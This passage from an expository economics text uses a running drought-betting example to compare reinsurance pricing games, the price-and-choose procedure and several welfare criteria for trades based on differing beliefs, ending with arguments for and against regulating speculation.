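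Suppose Anna quotes a price for claims on no drought, and Ben then decides how many to sell her. She quotes 54.5 cents and he sells 58,600, the same deal as when she alone misreported in the reporting game. They lose 12 percent of the competitive gain, compared with 26 percent when both misreported there, because only Anna holds back.

Ben might threaten to refuse any price below 62 cents. If Anna believed him, her best reply would be to quote 62 cents, so the threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium. But if she quoted 54.5 cents anyway, Ben would give up a gain of €4,300 by refusing. Economists exclude such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still that player's best choice after any earlier move, including moves that do not occur in equilibrium.

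### One price for every unit of cover

In *Bowley Insurance with Expected Utility Maximization of the Policyholders*, Boonen and Jiang (2023) study a risk-neutral insurer that sets a price per unit of cover. In their main example, the policyholder has a risk tolerance of 500 and a 40 percent chance of losing 1,000. By their formulas, the insurer charges 0.64 per unit and the policyholder buys cover for 51 percent of the loss. The insurer expects a profit of 122, and the policyholder gains 54. Full cover would produce a total gain of 234, so the two together forgo 58, about a quarter of that gain.

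The first unit of cover is worth 0.83 to the policyholder, and the last is worth 0.40, which is also its average cost to the insurer. Like the nearly risk-neutral Anna in the reporting game, the insurer stops selling early to keep its price up, and the two sides split the gains in proportions similar to those in that game.

Both sides could do better with a different kind of contract. If the insurer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of full cover for 580, the policyholder would be as well off as before and the insurer would expect a profit of 180. Boonen and Jiang prove that such an improvement exists whenever the policyholder buys less cover as the price rises, which holds for exponential and logarithmic utility but not for every utility function. They conclude that a government could intervene to make the market efficient. Letting the insurer price whole contracts would also remove the inefficiency,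 but the insurer could then charge 634 for full cover and keep the entire gain, leaving the policyholder worse off than in the inefficient market.

*Pareto and Bowley Reinsurance Games in Peer-to-Peer Insurance* (Boonen, Ng and colleagues, 2026) finds similar waste when a reinsurer sets prices for a pool of people who share their losses. With mean-variance preferences, the outcome is never efficient for the pool and the reinsurer together. In the paper's numerical examples, everyone still does better than without reinsurance. The paper also considers requiring the reinsurer to add the same percentage to every member's expected claims. This rule mainly helps members with riskier losses, and it can raise the total gain if the reinsurer is not very risk-averse.

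### When the price-setter takes the whole gain

In *Bowley vs. Pareto Optima in Reinsurance Contracting*, Boonen and Ghossoub study a reinsurer that can set a separate price for each state and an insurer that values every unit of cover equally, such as one that minimises Expected Shortfall. They prove that every Bowley solution is then Pareto efficient and leaves the insurer no better off than without reinsurance. Conversely, every efficient contract that leaves the insurer indifferent between buying reinsurance and going without is a Bowley solution.

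Suppose Ben wants to insure his crop and minimises Expected Shortfall at the 50 percent level. He thinks the chance of drought is 20 percent, so each drought security is worth 40 cents to him until he has covered the whole loss of €138,600. Anna is risk-neutral and agrees on the chance of drought, so a security costs her 20 cents on average. If she sets the price, she charges 40 cents and sells him full cover. Her expected gain is €27,700, and he gains nothing.

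In the competitive equilibrium, the price is 20 cents, because at any higher price Anna would want to sell an unlimited amount. Ben again buys full cover, but now he gains the €27,700 and Anna gains nothing. Boonen and Ghossoub report the same reversal for a class of risk measures when the market is complete. The efficiency loss is zero whether Anna or Ben gets the money.

They see their result as a warning against using the Bowley solution to design reinsurance, because the insurer has no reason to sign. Anna could give Ben a reason to sign by charging 39 cents, but he would still get almost none of the gain.

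### A second reinsurer

Competition between sellers can return most of the gain to the buyers. *Subgame Perfect Nash Equilibria in Large Reinsurance Markets* (Andraos, Ghossoub and Zhu, 2025) models a market with any number of insurers and reinsurers, who may hold different beliefs. The model divides each insurer's loss into thin layers, and the layer at level z pays out if the loss exceeds z. The reinsurers quote each insurer a price for each layer. The insurer then buys each layer from the cheapest reinsurer, or keeps the risk if the price exceeds what the cover is worth to it.

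Each reinsurer has a cost of bearing a layer, and the insurer has an amount it would pay to be rid of it. The equilibrium price is the second-lowest of these amounts, and whoever has the lowest bears the risk. A reinsurer that raised its price would lose the business, either to a rival or because the insurer would keep the risk. If it lowered its price, it would earn less on the layers it already sells or take on new ones at a loss.

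Andraos and colleagues prove that these prices form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that the outcome is Pareto efficient, if the reinsurers are risk-neutral or if all the insurers' losses rise and fall together. They assume that when prices tie, the insurer buys from the reinsurer with the lowest cost.

In the numerical example, three insurers minimise Expected Shortfall at levels of 10, 5 and 1 percent. Each expects an average loss of about 0.33. The first reinsurer is risk-neutral, expects a higher average loss of 0.40, and has added costs of 15 percent. The insurers still want to trade because they care mostly about large losses. The second reinsurer expects an average loss of 0.50 and has added costs of 10 percent.

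| Gain | One reinsurer | Two reinsurers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 0 | 0.555 |
| Insurer 2 | 0 | 0.784 |
| Insurer 3 | 0 | 1.320 |
| Reinsurer 1 | 2.933 | 0.273 |
| Reinsurer 2 | – | 0.001 |
| Total | 2.933 | 2.934 |

The total is the sum before rounding. Adding the second reinsurer raises the total by only 0.001, but it raises the insurers' share from nothing to 91 percent. By the model's formulas, the second reinsurer is cheaper only for layers between about 0.05 and 0.09, so it sells very little, but its quotes limit what the first reinsurer can charge for everything else.

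In both markets, the traders reach the largest total available to them, so the efficiency loss is zero. Measuring market power by efficiency loss would therefore detect none in either market, even though a monopolist takes the whole gain in the first. The extra 0.001 comes from adding a trader who can bear some layers more cheaply.

The reinsurers can achieve this efficiency because they know every insurer's valuation and can charge each one a different price for each layer.

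### The price-and-choose procedure

Pricing whole deals also removes the waste for other preferences. Ogaku applies this idea to risk sharing with price-and-choose, a procedure that Echenique and Núñez designed for choices from a finite menu. Ogaku extends the procedure to infinite menus of ways to share a loss.

With two participants, the procedure has two steps. The first participant posts a price for every option on an agreed menu. The second chooses an option and pays its price, which may be negative, to the first. The posted prices must average zero under weights the participants fixed in advance. Without this rule, the first could add any amount to all the prices, and the second would have to pay it.

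Suppose the menu contains three ways for Anna and Ben to share his crop loss, with equal weights. Both have exponential utility and a risk tolerance of €100,000, and both believe the chance of drought is 20 percent. Anna posts the prices in the table.

| Anna's share of the loss | Anna's certainty equivalent | Ben's certainty equivalent | Ben pays Anna | Anna after payment | Ben after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
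| None | €0 | −€47,000 | −€25,300 | −€25,300 | −€21,700 |
| Half | −€18,200 | −€18,200 | €3,500 | −€14,700 | −€21,700 |
| All | −€47,000 | €0 | €21,700 | −€25,300 | −€21,700 |

Each price is Ben's certainty equivalent for that option minus his average over the menu, so he is equally well off with all three. Anna can't push him lower, because the prices average zero. Ben's average result is therefore −€21,700 whatever she posts, and his best option is at least as good as the average.

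After payment, Anna has the chosen option's total minus a fixed amount that goes to Ben, so she wants the option with the largest total, which is the equal split. Ben has no reason of his own to prefer it, but he can't choose anything else in equilibrium. If he did, Anna could lower the price of the equal split by €10 and raise the other two prices by €5 each. He would then strictly prefer the equal split, and she would be more than €10,000 better off. Ogaku uses this argument to prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to an option with the largest total on the menu. Conversely, every option on the menu with the largest total is the outcome of some equilibrium.

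With more participants, everyone except the last posts prices in turn after seeing the earlier ones, and the last chooses the option. Each person in between pays the previous person's posted price and receives their own. The last two are in the same position as Anna and Ben, so the person before them can treat them as a single participant who cares about their combined certainty equivalent. Repeating this argument back to the first participant shows that the outcome maximises the combined certainty equivalent of the whole group.

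### How the outcome compares with the competitive one

Under price-and-choose, Anna takes half the loss, as she does in the competitive equilibrium, but what Ben pays her for it depends on who posts the prices and on the weights. The table shows gains relative to the position before trading, in which Ben bears the whole loss.

| | Ben pays Anna | Anna's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | €23,100 | €4,900 | €5,700 |
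| Anna posts prices, equal weights | €3,500 | −€14,700 | €25,300 |
| Ben posts prices, equal weights | −€3,500 | −€21,700 | €32,300 |
| Anna posts prices, 85% weight on "none" and 7.5% on each other option | €23,100 | €4,900 | €5,700 |

With equal weights, the outcome is efficient, but Anna would be better off refusing to take part. The averages treat the loss as if it belonged equally to her and Ben. That assumption suits Ogaku's main case, a syndicate whose members have already underwritten a risk together and must divide whatever they can't pass to outsiders. For a voluntary deal over Ben's crop, the weights would have to favour the option in which nothing changes, or Ben would have to pay Anna to join. The weights in the last row reproduce the competitive payment, but choosing them requires already knowing that payment.

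Whoever posts prices first keeps all of the group's gain above the averages. To share this gain, Ogaku adds an auction for the right to post first, in which the winner's bid goes to the other participants. Anna and Ben would each bid €3,500. Their net payments would be zero, and each would bear half the loss. This divides a joint loss equally, but if the crop is Ben's, Anna would be giving him insurance worth €18,200 without being paid for it.

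Ogaku's main menu consists of ways to share a loss, but the proof also works for other suitably bounded menus. If Anna and Ben used a menu that let Anna buy up to 130,000 claims on no drought, they would settle on 89,600, as in the competitive equilibrium of their bet. In general, if both parties have exponential utility and the competitive trade is on the menu, they make that trade with some side payment. Otherwise, they make the best trade on the menu.

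### What the participants must know

Participants can disagree about probabilities, and each can also be unsure which probabilities to use. In Ogaku's model, each participant assigns weights to a set of candidate distributions. For instance, members of a syndicate might consider one scenario in which rebuilding materials become scarce after a catastrophe and another in which further disasters follow. If they agree on the scenarios and weights, and judge each payoff only by its average in each scenario, they can efficiently split the loss in proportion to their tolerance for differences between scenarios. If they disagree, that split may be inefficient, but the procedure still leads to an efficient one.

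The participants must know all of this about one another, including each candidate distribution and its weight, whereas they need to know much less in the schedule game.

A mistake about the other side's beliefs can make the outcome inefficient. Suppose Ben believes the chance of drought is 30 percent, but Anna thinks he believes it is 20 percent and posts the prices in the table of options. Ben prefers to pay €21,700 and pass the whole loss to her. The total is €2,500 lower than if they had split the loss equally, and Anna is €10,500 worse off than she expected.

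## Whether the benchmark measures welfare when beliefs are mistaken

Anna thinks the chance of a drought is 20 percent, and Ben thinks it is 60 percent, so at least one of them is wrong. The competitive equilibrium of their bet still counts as a gain of €18,400, which is the sum of Anna's gain of €8,600, calculated at her probability, and Ben's gain of €9,800, calculated at his. At any single probability of drought, at most one of them gains from the bet. If the €18,400 is not a real gain in welfare, then a thin market that delivers only part of it may involve no welfare loss.

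### The same trades under one belief

Suppose an observer evaluates both sides of the bet using a 40 percent chance of drought, halfway between the two traders' opinions. Anna's competitive deal is then equivalent to a sure loss of €11,700, and Ben's to a sure loss of €7,000, so the total certainty equivalent falls by €18,700. The smaller trade in the reporting game lowers it by only €4,700. The competitive outcome is therefore €14,000 worse than the game's by the observer's belief, although it is €4,800 better by the traders' own beliefs.

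The total is negative whatever single belief P the observer uses. The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

U_i(C_i) = −δ_i log E_P[exp(−C_i/δ_i)] ≤ E_P[C_i]

The inequality is strict unless trader i's payoff is certain under P. The deals sum to zero in every state, so their expectations under P also sum to zero. The total certainty equivalent is therefore negative if anyone bears risk. A pure bet transfers money between traders and adds risk, so they can see a joint gain in it only if they use different probabilities.

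For Anna and Ben, the total depends only on the common chance of drought, p, and the number of claims traded, x, in units of 100,000:

total = −log[1 + p(1 − p)(eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2)]

The price does not appear, because it only divides the loss between the traders. The best value of x is zero, and for small trades the loss grows with the square of x. The game produces half the trade, so it causes about a quarter of the loss.

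If Ben is instead hedging a crop and agrees with Anna that the chance of drought is 20 percent, they already have a common belief, so the original ranking stands even if they are both wrong. Under exponential utility, each trader's efficient share of a common risk depends only on risk tolerance, so an equal split of the crop loss gives the largest total welfare under every common belief.

In the hardest case, Ben has the crop and also thinks the chance of drought is 60 percent. The table shows the total change in certainty equivalents compared with no trade.

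| | Own beliefs: game | Own beliefs: competitive | Both at 40%: game | Both at 40%: competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben only bets | +€13,600 | +€18,400 | −€4,700 | −€18,700 |
| Ben only hedges | +€7,800 | +€10,500 | +€8,600 | +€11,600 |
| Ben does both | +€40,900 | +€57,000 | +€11,400 | −€7,500 |

In the last row, Ben buys 158,900 drought securities in the competitive equilibrium and 77,300 in the game. To see why the smaller purchase does so much better, let L be his possible loss and x the number of securities he buys, both in units of 100,000. Under a common belief p, the trade changes the total by

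log[(1 − p + pe^L) / ((1 − p + pe^x)(1 − p + pe^(L−x)))]

Multiplying out the brackets shows that this is positive exactly when e^x + e^(L−x) is less than 1 + e^L, that is, when x lies between 0 and L, whatever the value of p. So under any common belief, Ben's purchase is beneficial if it covers less than his whole loss of €138,600, and best if it covers half. The competitive trade covers more than the whole loss. The trade in the game covers close to half, but only because the size of this disagreement happens to offset the traders' usual reluctance to trade. With a smaller disagreement, they would share too little of the crop risk.

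### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Economists usually defend the benchmark with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle has no force when unanimity is spurious, meaning that people agree for contradictory reasons.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Half of them want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The other half expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their valued way of life intact. Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give this agreement no weight.

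Anna and Ben's bet has the same structure. Each wants the outcome in which the other pays, and each thinks that outcome likely. Their reasons conflict, so an observer who relies only on those reasons has no basis for endorsing the bet. As Mongin acknowledges, the observer has no basis for opposing it either. His argument therefore undermines the figure of +€18,400 but does not establish −€18,700.

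Mongin considers limiting the principle to cases in which people agree about both probabilities and the desirability of outcomes. Taken literally, the limited principle would not support even Ben's crop insurance, because Ben and Anna disagree about who should have the money. Mongin also rejects it because even a shared opinion about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's draw. Anyone who draws white thinks the total number of white balls drawn is unlikely to be even, since the other person probably drew black. If both report that an even number is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even.

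The Pareto principle also conflicts formally with consistent social choice. Suppose an observer has one belief, ranks uncertain outcomes by expected utility and always endorses unanimous preferences. Theorems from 1979 onwards show that, when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, such an observer must in effect let one person's preferences determine the ranking. In the calculation above, for example, anyone who adds up Anna's and Ben's certainty equivalents under a single belief must reject a bet that both of them want.

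Recent work has tried giving society a more flexible attitude to probability, with limited success. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves an impossibility theorem for a general class of preferences. Satisfying the Pareto principle without ignoring someone remains difficult, even if the social preference can accommodate individual beliefs flexibly.

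*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who each regard a set of probabilities as plausible. Such a person judges option X at least as good as option Y only if X is at least as good under every probability in the set. The paper studies the principle that society should not judge X at least as good as Y if nobody does.

In their example, two politicians both think an event's probability could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. A reform would give one of them a utility of 30 if the event occurs and −70 if it doesn't, and would give the other the reverse. The status quo gives both zero. Neither politician judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each would gain in expectation at some probability in that range. But the reform gives them an average utility of −20 whether or not the event occurs. Spurious unanimity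 can therefore arise even when people have the same set of beliefs.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes are sufficiently diverse, a society following this principle can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people share one precise probability distribution. They avoid the impossibility by applying the principle only where tastes do not conflict. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies the related problem in which the probabilities are known. None of these results restores the Pareto argument for Anna and Ben's bet.

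### Trades that one belief could justify

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter version of the Pareto principle. Allocation f no-betting-Pareto dominates allocation g if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone affected by the change from g to f strictly prefers f, judging by his own belief.
- There is a single probability distribution under which all of them would strictly prefer f.

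Nobody has to hold the belief in the second condition. It only has to show that the trade could make sense without a disagreement.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that no bet between people who start with certain wealth can pass the test. For Anna and Ben, this follows from Jensen's inequality. Ben's crop insurance passes because he and Anna already share a belief that justifies it. When Ben both hedges and bets, the competitive trade fails because it over-insures him. The smaller trade in the game, which costs him 54 cents per security, passes because both traders would gain from it if they put the chance of drought anywhere between about 31 and 44 percent.

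The criterion is cautious in that neither the bet nor the absence of trade dominates the other. The absence of trade does not dominate because Anna and Ben both prefer to bet. Gilboa and colleagues remove the usual argument for the bet without claiming that the bet does harm.

They defend treating beliefs differently from tastes by comparing two mathematically identical markets. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they exchange fruit. In the other, two people disagree about next year's oil price and exchange payments that depend on it. Nobody can show Alice that she is wrong to like apples, but once the oil price is known, we can see that one of the bettors backed the wrong outcome. We also ask experts for probabilities, but it would be odd to ask them what our tastes should be.

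A regulator could apply the criterion without knowing what the traders believe. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) imagine an authority that asks the parties to a deal for a list of possible states, their positions before and after the deal, and a single belief under which nobody loses. The authority would choose a standard utility function for each kind of institution, with a more cautious one for a pension fund than for a hedge fund.

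One weakness of the test is that two successive trades can each pass it even though their combined effect fails. Gayer and colleagues show that traders can't combine such trades into a pure bet, provided each trade only redistributes existing wealth and benefits everyone involved.

The freedom to choose any hypothetical belief is more troubling. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, two people each invest 2 units in a joint project. It returns 3 to one of them in state 1, 3 to the other in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. Each is certain that the state in which he alone receives 3 will occur. The project passes the test because both would invest if all three states were equally likely. But under any mixture of their actual beliefs, state 3 has zero probability, and the project returns a total of 3 units on an investment of 4. Gilboa and colleagues reply that once we know someone is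 wrong, we can't rule out that everyone is. Mongin's urn example supports them, because the truth in it lies outside the range of individual opinions.

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, Unanimity Pareto dominance. Everyone affected must gain under each trader's belief, so that nobody thinks he is exploiting someone else's mistake. Suppose an entrepreneur will work sixteen hours a day for three years in return for half the profits of a company. She puts its chance of success at 90 percent. Her investor puts it at 30 percent, which is high enough for him to invest but too low for him to accept her side of the deal. The deal passes the no-betting test but fails this one. The same is true of the trade in the game when Ben both hedges and bets, because under Anna's belief of 20 percent he pays too much for his cover.

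These questions can arise even when traders don't start with unexplained differences of opinion. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which public information creates disagreement between two risk-averse traders, who each hold 5 units in all three states. After the information arrives, both prefer a trade that leaves one with 4.81, 5.30 and 4.81 units and the other with the remainder. This trade fails the no-betting test because the traders give up complete safety in order to bet.

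### Judging a bet without knowing who is right

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and conclude that some bets are harmful. They begin with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson over whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Joe put the probability at 90 percent and Bob put it at 10 percent. The loser would pay the winner $100, but settling the bet required cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected a net profit of $35, but the bet would leave the two together $50 poorer, whoever was right.

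Brunnermeier and colleagues call every weighted average of the traders' beliefs a reasonable belief, and evaluate everyone's expected utility under the same reasonable belief. They give two versions of their criterion:

- For a given social welfare function, allocation x is belief-neutral superior to y if expected welfare is at least as high under x for every reasonable belief, and higher for at least one.
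- Allocation y is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off under that belief. It is belief-neutral Pareto efficient if no reasonable belief permits such an improvement.

In the second version, the better allocation may vary with the belief. For Anna and Ben, the reasonable chances of drought range from 20 to 60 percent. At 20 percent, the bet is worth €8,600 to Anna and −€21,400 to Ben, so both would be better off if they cancelled it and Ben paid Anna €15,000. At 60 percent, it is worth −€28,600 to Anna and €9,800 to Ben, so Anna would have to pay Ben for both to gain from cancelling it. The bet is inefficient under every reasonable belief, but an observer who doesn't know the true chance of drought also doesn't know whom to compensate. Cancelling the bet without compensation makes both better off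 only if the true chance is between about 28 and 49 percent.

Not trading is belief-neutral efficient when Ben has no crop. When he has one, splitting the loss equally is efficient, whether or not he and Anna agree about the weather. In the mixed case, not trading leaves Ben with too much risk and competitive trade over-insures him, so both are inefficient.

The criterion can't always rank outcomes. Suppose Bob had thought that the pillow probably contained poison and that removing the poison would bring a benefit of $100. Cutting the pillow open would then be worthwhile under Bob's belief but wasteful under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in such cases.

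Speculation can also have useful side effects. In one model, two traders don't know whether they face risks worth hedging. One of them can pay to find out, but his trades would reveal the answer to the other for free, so he may decide not to. If the traders disagree, he also hopes to profit from betting, and he may then buy the information, which helps both of them hedge. If they disagree too much, the harm from the extra betting outweighs this benefit.

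The main condition for using the criterion is that the planner must know that at least some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues exclude people who only start from different prior beliefs. Anna and Ben's disagreement about which years of rainfall data are relevant need not reflect a psychological bias. An observer can be sure that at least one of them is wrong, but a planner who follows Brunnermeier and colleagues would need further evidence before overriding their judgement.

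### How mistaken traders lose their wealth

A trader with less accurate beliefs may lose little on a single bad bet, but can lose almost everything in complete markets that stay open for many years.

Suppose Anna and Ben have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, repeat their bet every summer and reinvest everything. Each summer multiplies a trader's wealth by the probability that trader gave to the weather that occurred, divided by its price. Both face the same price, so a summer without a drought multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Anna's by 0.4/0.8, or one half, and a drought multiplies it by 0.6/0.2, or three. If Anna is right and two summers in ten bring a drought, Ben's relative wealth after ten years is 9/256, and his share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to about 3 percent. The price approaches Anna's belief because she has most of the money.

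In the long run, the trader whose belief is closer to the truth in relative entropy ends up with nearly all the wealth. Closeness in relative entropy may differ from closeness in percentage points. If the true chance of drought were 40 percent, Anna and Ben would both be 20 points off, but Ben would be closer in relative entropy and would slowly gain nearly all the wealth.

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, study this process in a market where traders also earn income. There are two types of trader. In each period, one type receives one third of a constant total income and the other receives two thirds, with each equally likely to get the larger share. One type knows these odds, while the other thinks he has a 55 percent chance of getting the smaller share. In their simulations, the mistaken type's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100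 periods, and he accumulates debts worth about three years' income. He attributes his losses to bad luck and expects to end up with everything. His welfare loss, compared with a market in which everyone knows the true probabilities, is equivalent to a permanent 6.45 percent cut in consumption.

The general result is that if two traders disagree, any allocation that is efficient by their own beliefs and leaves both with something to consume is inefficient under the true probabilities, whatever those are. This includes market allocations that are efficient by the usual standard, which uses the traders' own beliefs.

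To compare markets without knowing the true probabilities, Blume and colleagues choose a set of probabilities that could be true and a set of beliefs that traders could hold. For each combination, they calculate the equilibrium and each trader's expected utility under the probabilities assumed to be true. They combine these utilities into one number, such as the utility of the worst-off trader, and judge the market by the lowest number across all combinations.

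In one comparison, the true probability is one half and each type's belief can range from 45 to 55 percent. The worst-off trader's utility can be as low as −2.139 with complete markets, but never falls below −2.011 if people can trade only a riskless bond. Full insurance under correct beliefs would give −2. Under the assumed utility function, the shortfalls from that level are equivalent to permanent consumption cuts of about 6.5 and 0.5 percent.

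The restricted market does so well partly because people can save in good years and spend in bad ones, which replaces much of the missing insurance. But in the one-period model Ben can't spread a summer's crop loss over time, so banning drought securities would cost him and Anna the whole €10,500 gain from hedging.

The result that mistaken traders are eventually ruined also depends on preferences. Blume and colleagues assume that the value of an extra euro grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which rules out exponential utility. If Ben had exponential utility, he would not reduce his bets as he became poorer. If Anna is right, he would lose an average of €16,100 every summer and go further into debt as long as someone would lend to him.

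### Duffie's three challenges

Some economists and lawyers want regulators to restrict trade of this kind. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, for instance, propose an agency that would approve new financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie (2014) poses three challenges to such proposals in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*.

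One objection concerns consent. Two investors may understand that they are trading only because they disagree, and that they can't both expect to profit under the same probabilities. If they still want to trade and no third party suffers, Duffie asks what entitles society to stop them. He is more open to intervention for gambling addicts, and accepts that policy should take account of speculation that endangers important financial firms. By his argument, a loss of €18,700 at an observer's probabilities is no reason to override Anna and Ben, two adults who reject those probabilities.

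Duffie also asks why policy should treat beliefs differently from other preferences. Ben would make the same choices if he agreed with Anna about the weather but valued money six times as much in a drought as otherwise. Economists accept trade based on such differences in the value of money. No one can tell from Ben's choices which description is right, so a rule that permits one kind of trade and forbids the other would treat identical behaviour differently.

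Gilboa and colleagues reply that probabilities have a meaning beyond the choices they explain, because people discuss them, revise them and ask for advice about them. This is persuasive for rainfall, where Anna and Ben can argue about data. It is weaker for a one-off event with no relevant record, and Duffie points out that traders often cannot test their beliefs statistically.

His remaining challenge is practical, since a regulator would have to distinguish bets from hedges, from trades based on costly research, and from the work of dealers, who take the other side of clients' trades at a price that offers them a profit. The competitive model shows how hard this is, because it treats endowments as part of beliefs. If Ben agreed with Anna about the weather but had a crop that would lose €179,200 in a drought, he would make the same trade as in their bet, and the measured gain would again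 be €18,400. But the trade would then share an existing risk instead of creating one, as the bet does. Duffie makes the same point with normally distributed risks.

A regulator who sees only orders and prices therefore can't measure how much of the benchmark comes from betting. The no-betting test requires the traders' positions because an inspector could check facts such as whether Ben has a crop. The inspector couldn't check whether a euro is really worth six times as much to him in a drought. On an anonymous exchange, it may not even be clear who traded with whom.

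### A case for permitting every voluntary trade

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, accept for the sake of argument that a regulator can observe beliefs and tastes separately. They then ask whether any rule for banning harmful trades could be consistent, and propose three conditions:

- Unanimity: the regulator approves every mutually desired trade among people who all hold the same belief.
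- Merge-proofness of autarky: if the regulator approves several unrelated trades, each among people with a common belief, he also approves them as one package.
- Independence of irrelevant trade: if the regulator approves a package of two unrelated trades, he also approves each of them alone.

They prove that the only rule meeting all three is laissez-faire, which permits every trade that all its participants want.

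An example with four traders shows why. The table restates it in terms of a wet or dry summer. The speculators are risk-neutral, and the farmers have logarithmic utility.

| | Holds before (wet, dry) | Chance of a wet summer | Trade (wet, dry) | Holds after (wet, dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculator 1 | 1, 1 | 2/3 | +1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Farmer 1 | 2, 0.1 | 2/3 | −1, +1 | 1, 1.1 |
| Speculator 2 | 1, 1 | 1/3 | −1, +1 | 0, 2 |
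| Farmer 2 | 0.1, 2 | 1/3 | +1, −1 | 1.1, 1 |

Each speculator can trade with the farmer who shares his belief. Unanimity requires the regulator to approve both trades, and merge-proofness requires him to approve them as a package. The four people would start and finish with the same holdings if the speculators traded with each other and the farmers did the same. Independence therefore requires the regulator to approve the speculators' trade on its own, and that trade is a pure bet. Crès and Tvede extend the argument to any mutually desired trade by adding suitable partners who share each original trader's belief.

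Each rival criterion must therefore break at least one of the conditions.

| Criterion | Unanimity | Merge-proofness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting-Pareto | Meets | Violates | Meets |
| Unanimity Pareto | Meets | Violates | Meets |
| Belief-neutral welfare, using mixtures of the traders' beliefs | Meets | Violates | Violates |
| Belief-neutral welfare, using a set unrelated to the traders' beliefs | Violates | Violates | Violates |

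The no-betting test violates merge-proofness. Each speculator trades only with a farmer who shares his belief, but the combined trades fail the test because no single belief would make both speculators want their trades. This counts against the test, since it is hard to see what is wrong with the combination. A regulator might try to avoid the problem by examining each contract separately. Crès and Tvede reply that who trades with whom can depend on arbitrary choices in a clearing house's accounts, and that traders would waste effort looking for partners who let them get around the rule.

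Crès and Tvede regard merge-proofness as the contentious condition and give an argument against it. Suppose a pill would either save two patients or kill them both, and one patient plans to take it while the other plans to refuse. A regulator who hears from only one of them has no grounds to object. If he hears from both, he knows that one of them will die. Crès and Tvede nevertheless fear that letting the state intervene whenever people act on incompatible beliefs would lead to intrusive government. For example, some people follow religious rules and others don't, and no single probability that God exists would justify both choices.

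Independence is also open to question. Crès and Tvede defend it on the grounds that removing one trade from a package adds no speculation. But an observer who values everyone's holdings under a single belief, such as an even chance of a wet summer, would find large gains for the farmers and no total gain for the speculators. The observer could approve the package for the farmers' sake but would have no reason to approve the speculators' trades alone.
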